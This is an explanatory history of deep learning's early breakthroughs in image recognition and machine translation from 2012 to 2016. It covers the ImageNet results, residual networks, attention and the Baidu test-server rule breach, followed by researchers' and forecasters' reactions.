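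Even 1.2 million pictures were too few to prevent a network of this size from overfitting, so Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on altered versions of each picture. They stored each picture at 256 × 256 pixels and used random 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions. They also varied the colours slightly, since an object remains the same in different light. Varying the colours cut the error on the first guess by more than 1 percentage point. For each test picture, they averaged the network's predictions over ten patches.

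Their other remedy for overfitting was dropout. For each training example, the program sets the output of every unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with probability 0.5. Because any unit may be missing, training favors features that are useful in combination with many different sets of other units. In testing, all units are on and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

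Training used batches of 128 pictures. For each weight w, the program updated a running step v and then the weight:

new v = 0.9 × v − 0.0005 × ε × w − ε × g

new w = w + new v

Here g is the slope of the loss for that weight, averaged over the batch, and ε is the step size. The first term carries over most of the previous step, which speeds up movement in a consistent direction. The middle term shrinks the weight slightly. The researchers started with ε at 0.01 and divided it by ten each of the three times progress stalled.

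The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. The researchers put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers, so some filters in the table receive only half of the maps in the layer below. About 90 passes through the training pictures took five to six days. The cards were GTX 580s, a model sold for video games, so many university laboratories could afford to repeat the experiment.

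### Which parts were new

Most of the techniques were already known. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation since around 1990, and had enlarged training sets with altered copies of pictures since at least 2003. Hinton and a colleague had published rectified units in 2010, and Cireşan's group had already run convolutional networks on graphics cards. Dropout was newer, as the Toronto group had introduced it in a separate paper only a few months earlier. The ImageNet dataset was three years old.

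The 2012 paper added a split across two cards, two adjustments to the layers, and a very fast program for convolution, which the researchers made public. They measured the effects of most of these separately. The second card allowed a larger network, which cut top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Evening out the strength of neighbouring filters' outputs cut it by another 1.2 points, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap cut it by 0.3.

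These gains are small next to the total improvement. On the 2010 test pictures, the network's error was 17.0 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for the best published result with older methods. The three measured gains add up to 2.7 points of that 8.7-point gap, though their combined effect may differ from their sum. Most of the rest probably came from training a large convolutional network on over a million pictures, which nobody had done before. Like the deep acoustic models in speech, the network mainly combined known methods with enough data and computing power to make them work.

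The researchers did not pre-train their network on unlabeled data, though they expected that doing so would help. They also wrote that all their experiments suggested they could get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets". This gave readers in 2012 a reason to expect more progress.

### Why people quote two error rates

Some accounts give the winning error of 2012 as 16.4 percent and others as 15.3 percent. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different entries. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks, trained only on the pictures that the organisers provided, lowered this to 16.4 percent.

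For the other entry, the team trained two more networks on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, which had 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, and then trained them further on the challenge's pictures. Averaging these two with the original five gave an error of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team at 26.2 percent, used no extra pictures, so the original five networks' 16.4 percent is the fairer comparison and the right figure for the yearly series.

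Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9 percent, meaning that all five of its guesses were wrong for about two pictures in five. The best earlier result was 60.9 percent. The 16.4 percent error rate depends a good deal on how many categories a system has to choose from.

### The winners from 2013 to 2015

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Main technical step |
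|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | Hand-designed features with linear classifiers |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Much longer lists of features, compressed to save memory |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | Large convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Better layer designs, several networks averaged |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | Deeper network with filters of several sizes side by side |
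| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | Residual connections and up to 152 layers |

Matthew Zeiler, who founded the company Clarifai, had worked on a method for showing which patterns in a picture make a given unit respond. A designer could use it to see which filters had learned little and change the network's layout accordingly, instead of only comparing final scores. Clarifai averaged several large networks chosen this way.

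GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, applies filters of different sizes to the same input, because an object may fill the picture or only a corner of it. This would normally need much more computation, but GoogLeNet avoids most of the increase by first combining many maps into fewer. Suppose a layer has 256 maps. A 3 × 3 filter over all of them needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, but only 576 if the network first condenses them into 64 maps. Reducing the computation allowed more layers and more filters per layer. The University of Oxford's network came second with an error rate of 7.3 percent. Its design was much plainer, with up to 19 layers of weights, which suggests that depth accounted for much of the gain.

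He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to ordinary networks eventually stopped working. They trained two such networks, with 18 and 34 layers. The 18-layer network's first guess was wrong for 27.9 percent of pictures, and the 34-layer network's was wrong for 28.5 percent. The deeper network also did worse on the training pictures, so the cause was not overfitting.

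This is odd, because a deeper network can always do at least as well in principle. One could copy the 18 trained layers and set the extra layers to pass their input on unchanged. The training procedure wasn't finding this solution or anything as good. The four Microsoft researchers therefore built "pass it on unchanged" into the network. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three, and added each block's input x to the result of its calculation:

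y = F(x) + x

For a block of two layers, F(x) = W₂ × max(0, W₁ × x), where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. F is called the residual because the layers need to learn only the difference between the block's input and the desired output. If the input is 3.0 and the desired output is 3.1, F has to produce 0.1. If the block should change nothing, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly.

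With these shortcuts, the error was 27.9 percent for 18 layers and 25.0 percent for 34. The shortcuts in this comparison added no weights, so the improvement can't have come from a bigger network. The researchers then built a 152-layer network, which was eight times as deep as Oxford's but needed fewer calculations per picture, 11.3 billion against 19.6 billion. Averaging the outputs of several such networks gave the winning error of 3.57 percent.

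Kaiming He and his colleagues were less sure why ordinary deep networks train badly. The usual explanation was that corrections fade as they pass back through the layers, but the team checked for this and didn't find it. They guessed that very deep ordinary networks learn extremely slowly, and left the question open. They had found a fix before anyone fully understood the problem, as speech researchers had with pre-training.

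Progress depended less on extra training data than it had in speech. The training set for the main ImageNet contest stayed at 1.28 million pictures from 2012 on, while the winning error fell from 16.4 to 3.6 percent. Better designs and more computation must therefore account for nearly all of the fall, though the results don't show how much each contributed. The 2012 forecast was right about further progress, but that progress didn't require bigger datasets. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25 percent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

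### How quickly other teams switched

In 2012 the Toronto group was one of six teams in the classification contest, and the runners-up still relied on hand-designed features. In 2013 there were 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used them.

Established groups gave up methods they had spent years on. Oxford's error fell from 27.0 percent in 2012, with hand-designed features, to 7.3 percent in 2014, with deep networks. The University of Amsterdam's fell from 29.6 percent to 12.1 percent over the same two years. Newcomers could catch up quickly. Andrew Howard, who entered alone from his own consulting firm, had an error of 8.1 percent in 2014, about the same as a team from Microsoft Research.

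The public code and affordable hardware made it easy to switch to neural networks. After the common test, the old methods were hard to justify, because each team had tuned its own system as well as it could and a network still won by almost 10 points.

### From naming objects to finding them

A network trained to classify photographs also turned out to be useful for other tasks. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw early signs of this in their network's layer 7, whose 4,096 outputs together describe the picture. When they searched for pictures with similar outputs, a photograph of a dog brought up other dogs and an elephant brought up other elephants, often in quite different poses and with little pixel-by-pixel similarity. They had only a handful of examples, but these suggested that the layer had learned something about objects that other programs could use.

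Object detection provided a proper test. In this task a system has to find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around each, and a box usually counts as correct if

area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either box > 0.5

where the other box is one that a person drew. The score is called mean average precision. The scoring program goes through a system's boxes for one category, starting with the most confident, and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of objects found so far). It averages the precision over the levels of recall, and then averages over the categories. If a picture set contains two dogs and a system's three boxes are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, an average of 0.83. Higher is better.

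The University of Amsterdam won the first detection contest in 2013 with a score of 22.6 percent. Its system relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley then built R-CNN, which made the network central. A separate program proposes image regions that may contain an object, the network turns each region into a list of numbers, and classifiers use those numbers to identify the object, if there is one. The network learned first from the classification pictures and then from the smaller set of detection pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues report that R-CNN scored 31.4 percent on the same test.

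Training on the additional classification pictures gave R-CNN an advantage, but this alone doesn't explain the gap of nearly 9 points. When NEC added the pictures to its 2013 detection system, the score rose by only 1.3 points. R-CNN's network probably benefited more because it could learn general features from them, such as fur or wheels, and reuse these features for detection.

The winning detection score rose to 43.9 percent in 2014, again for GoogLeNet. Part of this gain came from a larger training set, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each increase in data added only about 1 to 4 points. In 2015 He and colleagues reported that replacing Oxford's network with a deeper residual one improved detection on another benchmark, COCO, by a relative 28 percent.

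So better scores in sorting photographs did lead to better scores elsewhere, at least within vision and after more training with new labels. The detection scores also show how narrow the sorting task was. The organisers took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved in each category. These results averaged 94.6 percent for naming objects but only 44.7 percent for detecting them. The best detection score for butterflies was almost perfect, while the best for the hardest category was 8 percent. Thin objects such as flutes and nails were among the hardest to detect.

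### Baidu and the test server

Between contests, the organisers kept the test server open so that researchers could score new methods, with a limit of two submissions a week. In early 2015 a team at Baidu claimed an error of 4.58 percent, the best result so far. Google and Microsoft had errors between 4.8 and 4.94 percent, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*, and all three were below the 5.1 percent error of one trained person.

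The ImageNet organisers reported on 2 June 2015 that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The submission limit allowed about 48 in that period. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

Extra submissions help even though the labels stay secret. A team can submit many slightly different versions and report the luckiest one, or use the scores to decide what to try next, so that the test pictures become a kind of training set. By a rough calculation, with 100,000 pictures and a true error of about 4.6 percent, chance typically moves a score by 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good systems would score about 0.18 points too well if their mistakes were unrelated, and Baidu's lead was 0.22. Luck would have given Baidu less than 0.18 points, because versions of the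 same network make many of the same mistakes, but choosing new designs by their test scores could have added more. In Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015), Zeiler, the 2013 winner, called the case "exactly why there is a held-out test set".

The organisers said that the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu's team to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. The press reported this as a disqualification. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed its lead scientist, Ren Wu, and said that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit (South China Morning Post, *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*). Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

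The Baidu case affects the ranking of three companies in the spring of 2015 much more than it affects the trend in error rates. Baidu's result was never part of the yearly series, and Microsoft's winning error, which the ImageNet organisers announced on 10 December, was a full percentage point lower than the one Baidu had claimed.

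## Machine translation, 2013 to 2016

Translation was the last of the three fields to change, and it was the weakest example when people began to argue that deep learning's fast progress made safety work urgent. At ImageNet in 2012, one neural network beat every older system by almost 10 percentage points. No neural network beat a phrase-based translation system on a large test until September 2014. The system it beat was a standard program with default settings, and the best phrase-based systems still scored higher than the network.

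### Networks inside the older systems

As in speech, researchers first used networks for one part of an existing system. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe how a team at the American company Raytheon BBN kept its translation program and added a network that judges each word of a candidate translation. The network estimates

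P(translation | source) ≈ the product, over all words tᵢ, of P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₃, Sᵢ)

where tᵢ is the i-th word of the translation and Sᵢ is a window of eleven source words around the one that tᵢ translates. Each estimate therefore depends on fourteen other words. A model based on counts can't do this, because a particular sequence of fifteen words almost never occurs twice. The network can, because it first turns each word into a list of 192 numbers. Training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so what the network learns about one word carries over to others.

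At first, the network took about 11 seconds of computing per source word, because to produce a true probability it had to score all 32,000 words in its vocabulary and divide by the total. The team changed the training so that the total stayed close to 1, which let the program skip the division and score only the word it needed. They also stored the results of the first layer's multiplications in a table. Together these changes made the network about 10,000 times faster.

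Translation researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, so a score of 0.528 becomes 52.8. On a NIST test from 2012, the networks raised BBN's score from 49.8 to 52.8 for Arabic into English and from 33.4 to 34.7 for Chinese into English. The Arabic baseline was already slightly better than BBN's winning system from the 2012 evaluation, so the networks improved on the best previous Arabic result.

BBN also added the networks to a much simpler program, without the many features its engineers had refined over the years. This raised the program's Arabic score from 43.4 to 49.7, almost exactly what the full system scored without the networks. As in speech, the networks helped less when added to a system that engineers had already spent years improving.

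Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, a group led from the University of Montreal, tried something similar for English into French. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), they used a network to give every entry in a phrase table an extra score. BLEU rose from 33.30 to 33.87, and to 34.64 when they also added a neural language model. These scores can't be compared directly with BBN's much higher ones, because the Arabic test had four reference translations for each sentence and the French test had one.

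### One network for the whole sentence

The Montreal network could also generate translations, although its designers did not yet use it that way. It consisted of two recurrent networks, an encoder that reads a phrase and a decoder that writes one. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used the same design to translate whole sentences without a phrase table. All three worked at Google, and Ilya Sutskever had been one of the three researchers behind the winning ImageNet network. They credit Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013) with first turning an entire input sentence into one list of numbers.

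The encoder reads the sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, which it updates after each word. The difficulty is to stop later words from wiping out earlier ones. In the Montreal version, each number h in the state changes by the rule

new h = z × old h + (1 − z) × candidate

The network computes both the candidate value and the "gate" z, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current word and the old state. If z is close to 1, the old number passes through almost unchanged, so the network can carry information across many words. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results from ordinary units without gates. The Google team used long short-term memory, an older and more complicated unit with the same purpose.

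After the last word, the encoder's state represents the whole sentence. In Google's model it was a list of 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The decoder starts from this list, v, and writes the translation word by word:

P(y₁, y₂, … | source) = P(y₁ | v) × P(y₂ | v, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, y₁, y₂) × …

At every step the decoder gives a probability to each of the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary and to a marker that ends the sentence. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder, and continues until it picks the marker.

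Always picking the most probable next word can lead to a poor translation. Suppose the decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.6 and "la" 0.4, but the most probable word after "le" has a probability of only 0.5, while the most probable word after "la" has 0.9. The pair starting with "le" has a probability of 0.30 and the pair starting with "la" has 0.36, so starting with the less probable word gives the more probable pair. Beam search deals with this by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends all of them with every possible word, then discards all but the most probable few. Google's program kept up to twelve, though keeping two gave most of the benefit.

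The researchers also found that the model worked much better when it read the English sentence backwards. Suppose a, b, c translate as A, B, C. In the normal order, a b c A B C, every word is three places from its translation. Reversing the English gives c b a A B C, which puts a, b and c one, three and five places from their translations. The average distance is the same, but the first word is now next to its translation. The team thought this made it easier for training to get started, though they had no complete explanation.

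They trained the model on 12 million sentence pairs. It had 384 million weights, over six times as many as the ImageNet network of 2012, and training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. The test came from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest compares systems on news articles.

| System, English into French | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network, normal word order | 26.17 |
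| One network, reversed input | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five networks with reversed input, averaged | 34.81 |
| Baseline, with the five networks helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |

Beating the baseline took five networks, and the baseline was Moses, a free phrase-based translation program, with its default settings. The best result that involved a network still relied on Moses to propose the translations. But the model was a first attempt with a limited vocabulary, and it lost points whenever the reference contained a word outside that vocabulary. The paper makes a fair case that the model could improve a lot.

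The scores also depend on which program computes them. The best system's translations scored 35.8 on the contest's website and 37.0 with the program the Google team used. This 1.2-point difference is almost as large as the networks' 1.5-point lead over the baseline, so the lead is meaningful only because the same program scored both.

Readers who relied on summaries could get too favorable an impression of the Google result. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) described the Google score as equal to the best published results from non-neural systems, but the Google paper reports a score more than 2 points lower.

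### Why long sentences failed

The Montreal group tested its own model on whole sentences and got much worse results. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reports a BLEU score of 13.92 on the same English-French test, against 33.30 for Moses. On sentences of 10 to 20 words, the network scored 20.99 and Moses 32.00. On sentences of that length with no words unknown to the network, the scores were 27.03 and 35.40. Length and unknown words explained more than half of the gap.

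One of the long test sentences is about how to reconcile a state's promise of "adequate access" to licensed marijuana with its ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network's translation is fairly smooth French, but it is about preventive questions that arise in balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company, which has almost nothing to do with the original. The translation from Moses, a phrase-based system, is clumsy and garbled at the end, but it keeps the marijuana, the ban and the school. A phrase-based system translates a sentence piece by piece, so it rarely loses the subject altogether. A lost subject may also be harder to spot in a network's translation, because a reader who can't check the original can judge only by the fluency.

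Cho and colleagues suspected that their system translated long sentences worse because the encoder passed the decoder a list of fixed length. The encoder had 1,000 units to hold any sentence, and they supposed that it dropped some topics to keep others. Training only on sentences of up to 30 words might also have explained the decline, but they saw a similar decline when they trained on sentences of up to 50. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) proposed cutting long sentences into pieces and translating each separately, which improved the results.

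The Google team, however, was surprised that its model did well on long sentences, and attributed this to reversing the input. The model's list was also several times longer. So a fixed-length list did not always prevent good translation of long sentences, though a larger model only postpones the problem of fitting ever longer sentences into the same space.

### Attention

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern from Jacobs University in Germany, and the Montreal researchers Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the fixed-length list of numbers in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a separate list for every source word, and the decoder takes a different mixture of these lists each time it writes a word. This mechanism, called attention, later became central to general-purpose language models.

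The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards. Joining their states at word j gives a list hⱼ, which describes that word together with its surroundings. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network a compares the decoder's current state sᵢ₋₁ with each source word:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

A high score means that source word j matters for the next word of the translation. The model then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

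αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / (exp(eᵢ₁) + exp(eᵢ₂) + …)

Finally it adds up the source words' lists in proportion to their weights:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + …

The decoder uses cᵢ, its own state and the previous word to choose the next word. The training data doesn't mark which words correspond. Backpropagation adjusts the comparing network along with the rest of the model, so the model learns to put weight where it helps the translation.

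One of the paper's examples contains "European Economic Area", which is "zone économique européenne" in French, with the words in the opposite order. Suppose that before the first French word the scores for the three English words are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With similar made-up scores for the other two words, the weights would be:

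| French word | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| économique | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| européenne | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

For "zone", the decoder would receive 0.09h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.67h₃, which is mostly information about "Area". The real model also jumped ahead to "Area" and then worked backwards one word at a time. Spreading the weight over several words is also useful, because a system translating "the" in "the man" has to know the next word to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'".

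Bahdanau and colleagues compared models with and without attention, using the same training text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language:

| System, English into French | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Network with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Network with attention, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
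| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention raised the score by about 9 points, a very large gain for one change, and the score no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long sentence, the older model translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the new one translated it correctly. Attention required more computation, because the model needs a weight for every pair of source and target words. A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation needs 400 weights, and a 50-word sentence with a 50-word translation needs 2,500.

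The paper's claim to match the phrase-based system rests on the last column, which leaves out every sentence with a word outside the vocabulary. On the full test, Moses was almost 5 points ahead, though it had the advantage of a language model trained on an additional 418 million words of French.

Attention did not fully solve the problem of translating long sentences. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that, on news translated from English into Spanish, a network with attention was better overall than a phrase-based system but worse on sentences of 60 or more units (words or parts of words). Above 80 units, the network's translations were much worse, mainly because they ended too early.

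### Rare words

Unknown words were now the main obstacle. A decoder has to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary at each step, so researchers kept only the most frequent words and replaced all others with a single marker. In the Montreal group's first experiments, the 15,000 most frequent words covered about 93 percent of the text. The other words are often names, which readers most need. Google's model translated the name of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, as "Ulrich" followed by the marker.

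When the decoder writes the marker for an unknown word, a program can find the source word with the largest attention weight and replace the marker with either that word's translation from a bilingual dictionary or the word itself. This simple repair works for names, but it can't choose the right ending for a verb.

Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, made the vocabulary larger. During training, their method estimates the total over all words from a sample of them, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the vocabulary. When translating, the program chooses from a small selection of likely words for each sentence. That December, they reported that several such networks combined scored about as well on BLEU as the best existing systems for translating English into French and German.

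*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) got rid of the fixed list of whole words. Its method, byte pair encoding, starts with single letters and finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text. It merges this pair into a new symbol and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single symbols, while a rare name such as Hackenberg might become "Hack", "en" and "berg". The network can then spell out words that were not in its training text. The method also helps with languages such as German and Finnish, which build long words from shorter parts.

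### What the results supported at the end of 2015

By then it was fair to conclude that a single network could learn to translate from examples, without a phrase table or a separate language model. On two language pairs, it translated about as well as systems that specialists had worked on for years. Within about a year, researchers had also found workable remedies for its two known weaknesses, long sentences and rare words, so it was reasonable to expect further gains.

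Neural networks had only matched the existing record on the English-French test. A chart of neural systems alone would have shown a steep rise because they started far behind, but a chart of the best translation by any method would have shown much less improvement. Anyone who cited translation in 2015 as a third breakthrough, alongside speech and image recognition, was relying on a forecast of further progress.

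Established translation groups were also slower to give up their old methods than vision researchers had been. For a 2015 contest in translating German talks into English, Peter, Toutounchi and colleagues (2015) at RWTH Aachen University still used phrase-based systems to produce candidate translations and neural networks to re-rank them.

WMT's 2015 contest drew 68 entries from 24 institutions, among them the University of Montreal. The organisers based the official ranking on human judgment because they did not think automatic scores were enough. In *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) explain that each judge saw the source sentence, a human translation and up to five anonymous machine translations, and ranked the machine translations from best to worst. The judges were researchers, mostly from the competing teams, and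 their rankings yielded 542,732 comparisons between pairs of systems. These comparisons measured the systems' quality only relative to one another.

### The change in 2016

The results were clearer the next year. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, count 102 entries in 12 translation directions, with 150 judges. To separate real differences from luck, the organisers recomputed the ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the judgments and grouped systems whose ranks overlapped. For Czech into English, the ranking in WMT (2016), the organisers' presentation, has a neural system from the University of Edinburgh first and a phrase-based one from Johns Hopkins University second, with no ties for either place. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) describe Edinburgh's neural systems in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems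 for WMT 16*. Edinburgh also entered phrase-based systems that year.

Google then replaced the phrase-based system behind its public translation service for several major language pairs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) combines an encoder, a decoder and attention with word pieces similar to those of byte pair encoding. Much of the work was practical. Longer translations scored lower because more probabilities were multiplied together, so the engineers adjusted the scores for length to keep the search from favouring short ones. They also penalised translations that left parts of the source sentence without attention. To make the system fast enough for public use, they stored its numbers at lower precision. Training took roughly a week on many processors.

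Human raters compared the new system's translations side by side with the old one's. Google reported in the paper that the new system made roughly 60 percent fewer errors on several popular language pairs. Google was evaluating its own products, but the old system was a strong one that millions of people used, which made it a more demanding baseline than Moses with default settings.

The same system's gains look smaller when measured by BLEU. Constantin quotes scores of 40.4 for English into French and 26.3 for English into German. The French score is 3.4 points above that of the best system in the 2014 contest, a gain of about 9 percent in two years. That is too large to be explained by the choice of scoring program, but it is far from a 60 percent cut in errors. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they have different baselines and cover different texts. Still, someone's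 judgment of the pace of progress would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

In January 2017, Constantin thought it was unclear whether neural networks improved BLEU scores, and she speculated that deep learning might work better on images and sound than on symbols. Her doubt would have been reasonable in 2014, but it was too strong by 2017, given Google's French score and the fact that human judges had ranked the Edinburgh system first.

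She was right to be wary of BLEU, though. For *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues had more than 30 professional translators correct English-to-Czech output from neural systems of differing quality. Translators changed less when the system was better, but BLEU did not reliably predict how long they took or how good the final text was. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had found a much steadier link between BLEU and working time with phrase-based systems.

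## What researchers and forecasters first concluded, 2012 to 2014

Within about two years of these results, specialists in speech and vision accepted that deep networks were a better way to transcribe speech and sort photographs. Forecasts from the time show little sign of the much broader conclusion that AI as a whole was speeding up. Researchers in other parts of AI mostly described slow progress, and their predictions of when machines would match people were about the same as before 2012.

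### Who changed their minds

The best record of what speech researchers concluded is the joint review that the four research groups published in November 2012. Hinton and colleagues were convinced that deep networks worked better than the older methods, but they wrote that Gaussian mixtures were so successful that any new method would struggle to beat them. They also thought that the biggest single advance in speech recognition was the introduction, nearly forty years earlier, of a way to train hidden Markov models.

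Some speech researchers remained pessimistic. According to Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Roger Moore, who later compiled the surveys of speech researchers' expectations, argued in 2012 that progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. Microsoft's network had already reached 16.1 percent on Switchboard calls in 2011, but Moore may have had harder recordings in mind, such as meetings.

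Vision researchers had to change their views more. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that in 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference". Many also doubted that a huge collection of labelled pictures, such as ImageNet, would help. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet, says in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

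Sceptics in the field had wanted to see neural networks succeed on the real-world pictures they used themselves, and in 2012 the Toronto group's network did. At a workshop in Florence that October, people were impressed by the group's results but argued about whether the method would also help with detecting objects and whether other groups could repeat it. Doubters and believers both tried it, and the contest entries of 2013 and 2014 reflect their results. Hinton recalls that by 2013 "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets".

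Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, wrote in a 2013 email that Grace reprints, "The entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned". LeCun was not neutral, since the winning network was descended from his own. But Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who was much more pessimistic about the field, agreed about the size of the win. He wrote in another email that Hinton's entry "blew previous work and the competition out of the water", though he named the wrong contest. Davis still thought that software for most vision and language tasks levels off well below human ability and then improves very slowly. This was reasonable at the time, because he had seen that pattern in many fields and a single jump in one field wasn't enough to overturn it.

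### What Google bought

Google quickly bought the company that Hinton had formed with his two students, and LeCun remarked that it was really buying the three people. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* recounts that six months later Google reported dramatic improvements in image recognition. In May 2015 Sundar Pichai, a Google executive, announced that the company had cut its speech recognition error rate from 23 to 8 percent in two years. The 23 percent must come from different recordings than the 2012 review used, because Google's network already had an error rate of 12.3 percent on those, so the announcement is weak evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

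The purchase shows that Google, which had enormous numbers of photographs and voice recordings, expected the method to pay off. The company did not need an opinion about when machines would match people to make that decision.

People close to the work also didn't credit a new idea. LeCun's explanation included only a known method, fast code, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks, and according to the Edge essay, faster processors made the difference. This could support either side of the later argument. If computers had finally become fast enough for an old idea to work, the jump might happen only once. But computing power was still growing, so it might lead to further advances.

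### The front page and the ladder

The news reached the general public on 23 November 2012, when the New York Times ran a front-page article, "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs". *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, gives the date and placement. In passages quoted by VentureBeat, the Times described "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and finding promising molecules for new drugs, and said the programs' growing speed and accuracy were new.

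The most important result was that the same way of learning worked in several fields, whereas each older method had suited only one. But researchers had to train a separate network for each task, and a network that could name dog breeds couldn't transcribe a word.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied in the New Yorker the same month. He granted that Hinton had built a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", by which he meant human-level AI. Marcus told VentureBeat in 2022 that getting there would require solving causal understanding, natural language understanding and reasoning, and that there had still been little progress on these. He favours combining neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

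In a later interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus says that Google Translate could translate a news story, but that nobody would rely on it for a legal document, and that no program could write a summary of an article that a reader could trust. Average scores such as BLEU can rise a lot without a system becoming reliable enough for such uses.

Marcus didn't dispute any test result. He thought the missing abilities were of a different kind, so further gains in naming pictures wouldn't prove him wrong, but it would count against him if networks of the same type began to reason about causes. His comparison with a ladder to the moon is weak because it assumes the point in dispute. A ladder clearly can't reach the moon however long it gets, but in 2012 nobody knew how far larger networks would go.

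In 2022, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that 2012 brought "some qualitative breakthroughs" in matching pictures to benchmark labels, and that any grander claim was hype.

### How much of the distance in twenty years?

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson tried to measure the pace of AI by asking people who had watched the field for a long time. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI where he had presented work, and considered how far the field had come. The most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7 percent of its sentences true and 7.9 percent relevant and worth saying about the video. Hanson thought this was pretty good, given how hard the problem is.

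He then put the same question to others with about twenty years in their subfield. He asked how much of the distance from its state twenty years ago to human-level ability the subfield had covered, and whether progress had noticeably sped up. He asked them to judge the subfield as it was defined at the start of that period, because otherwise they might pick out the topics that had done well.

| Year | Person | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
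|---|---|---|---|---|
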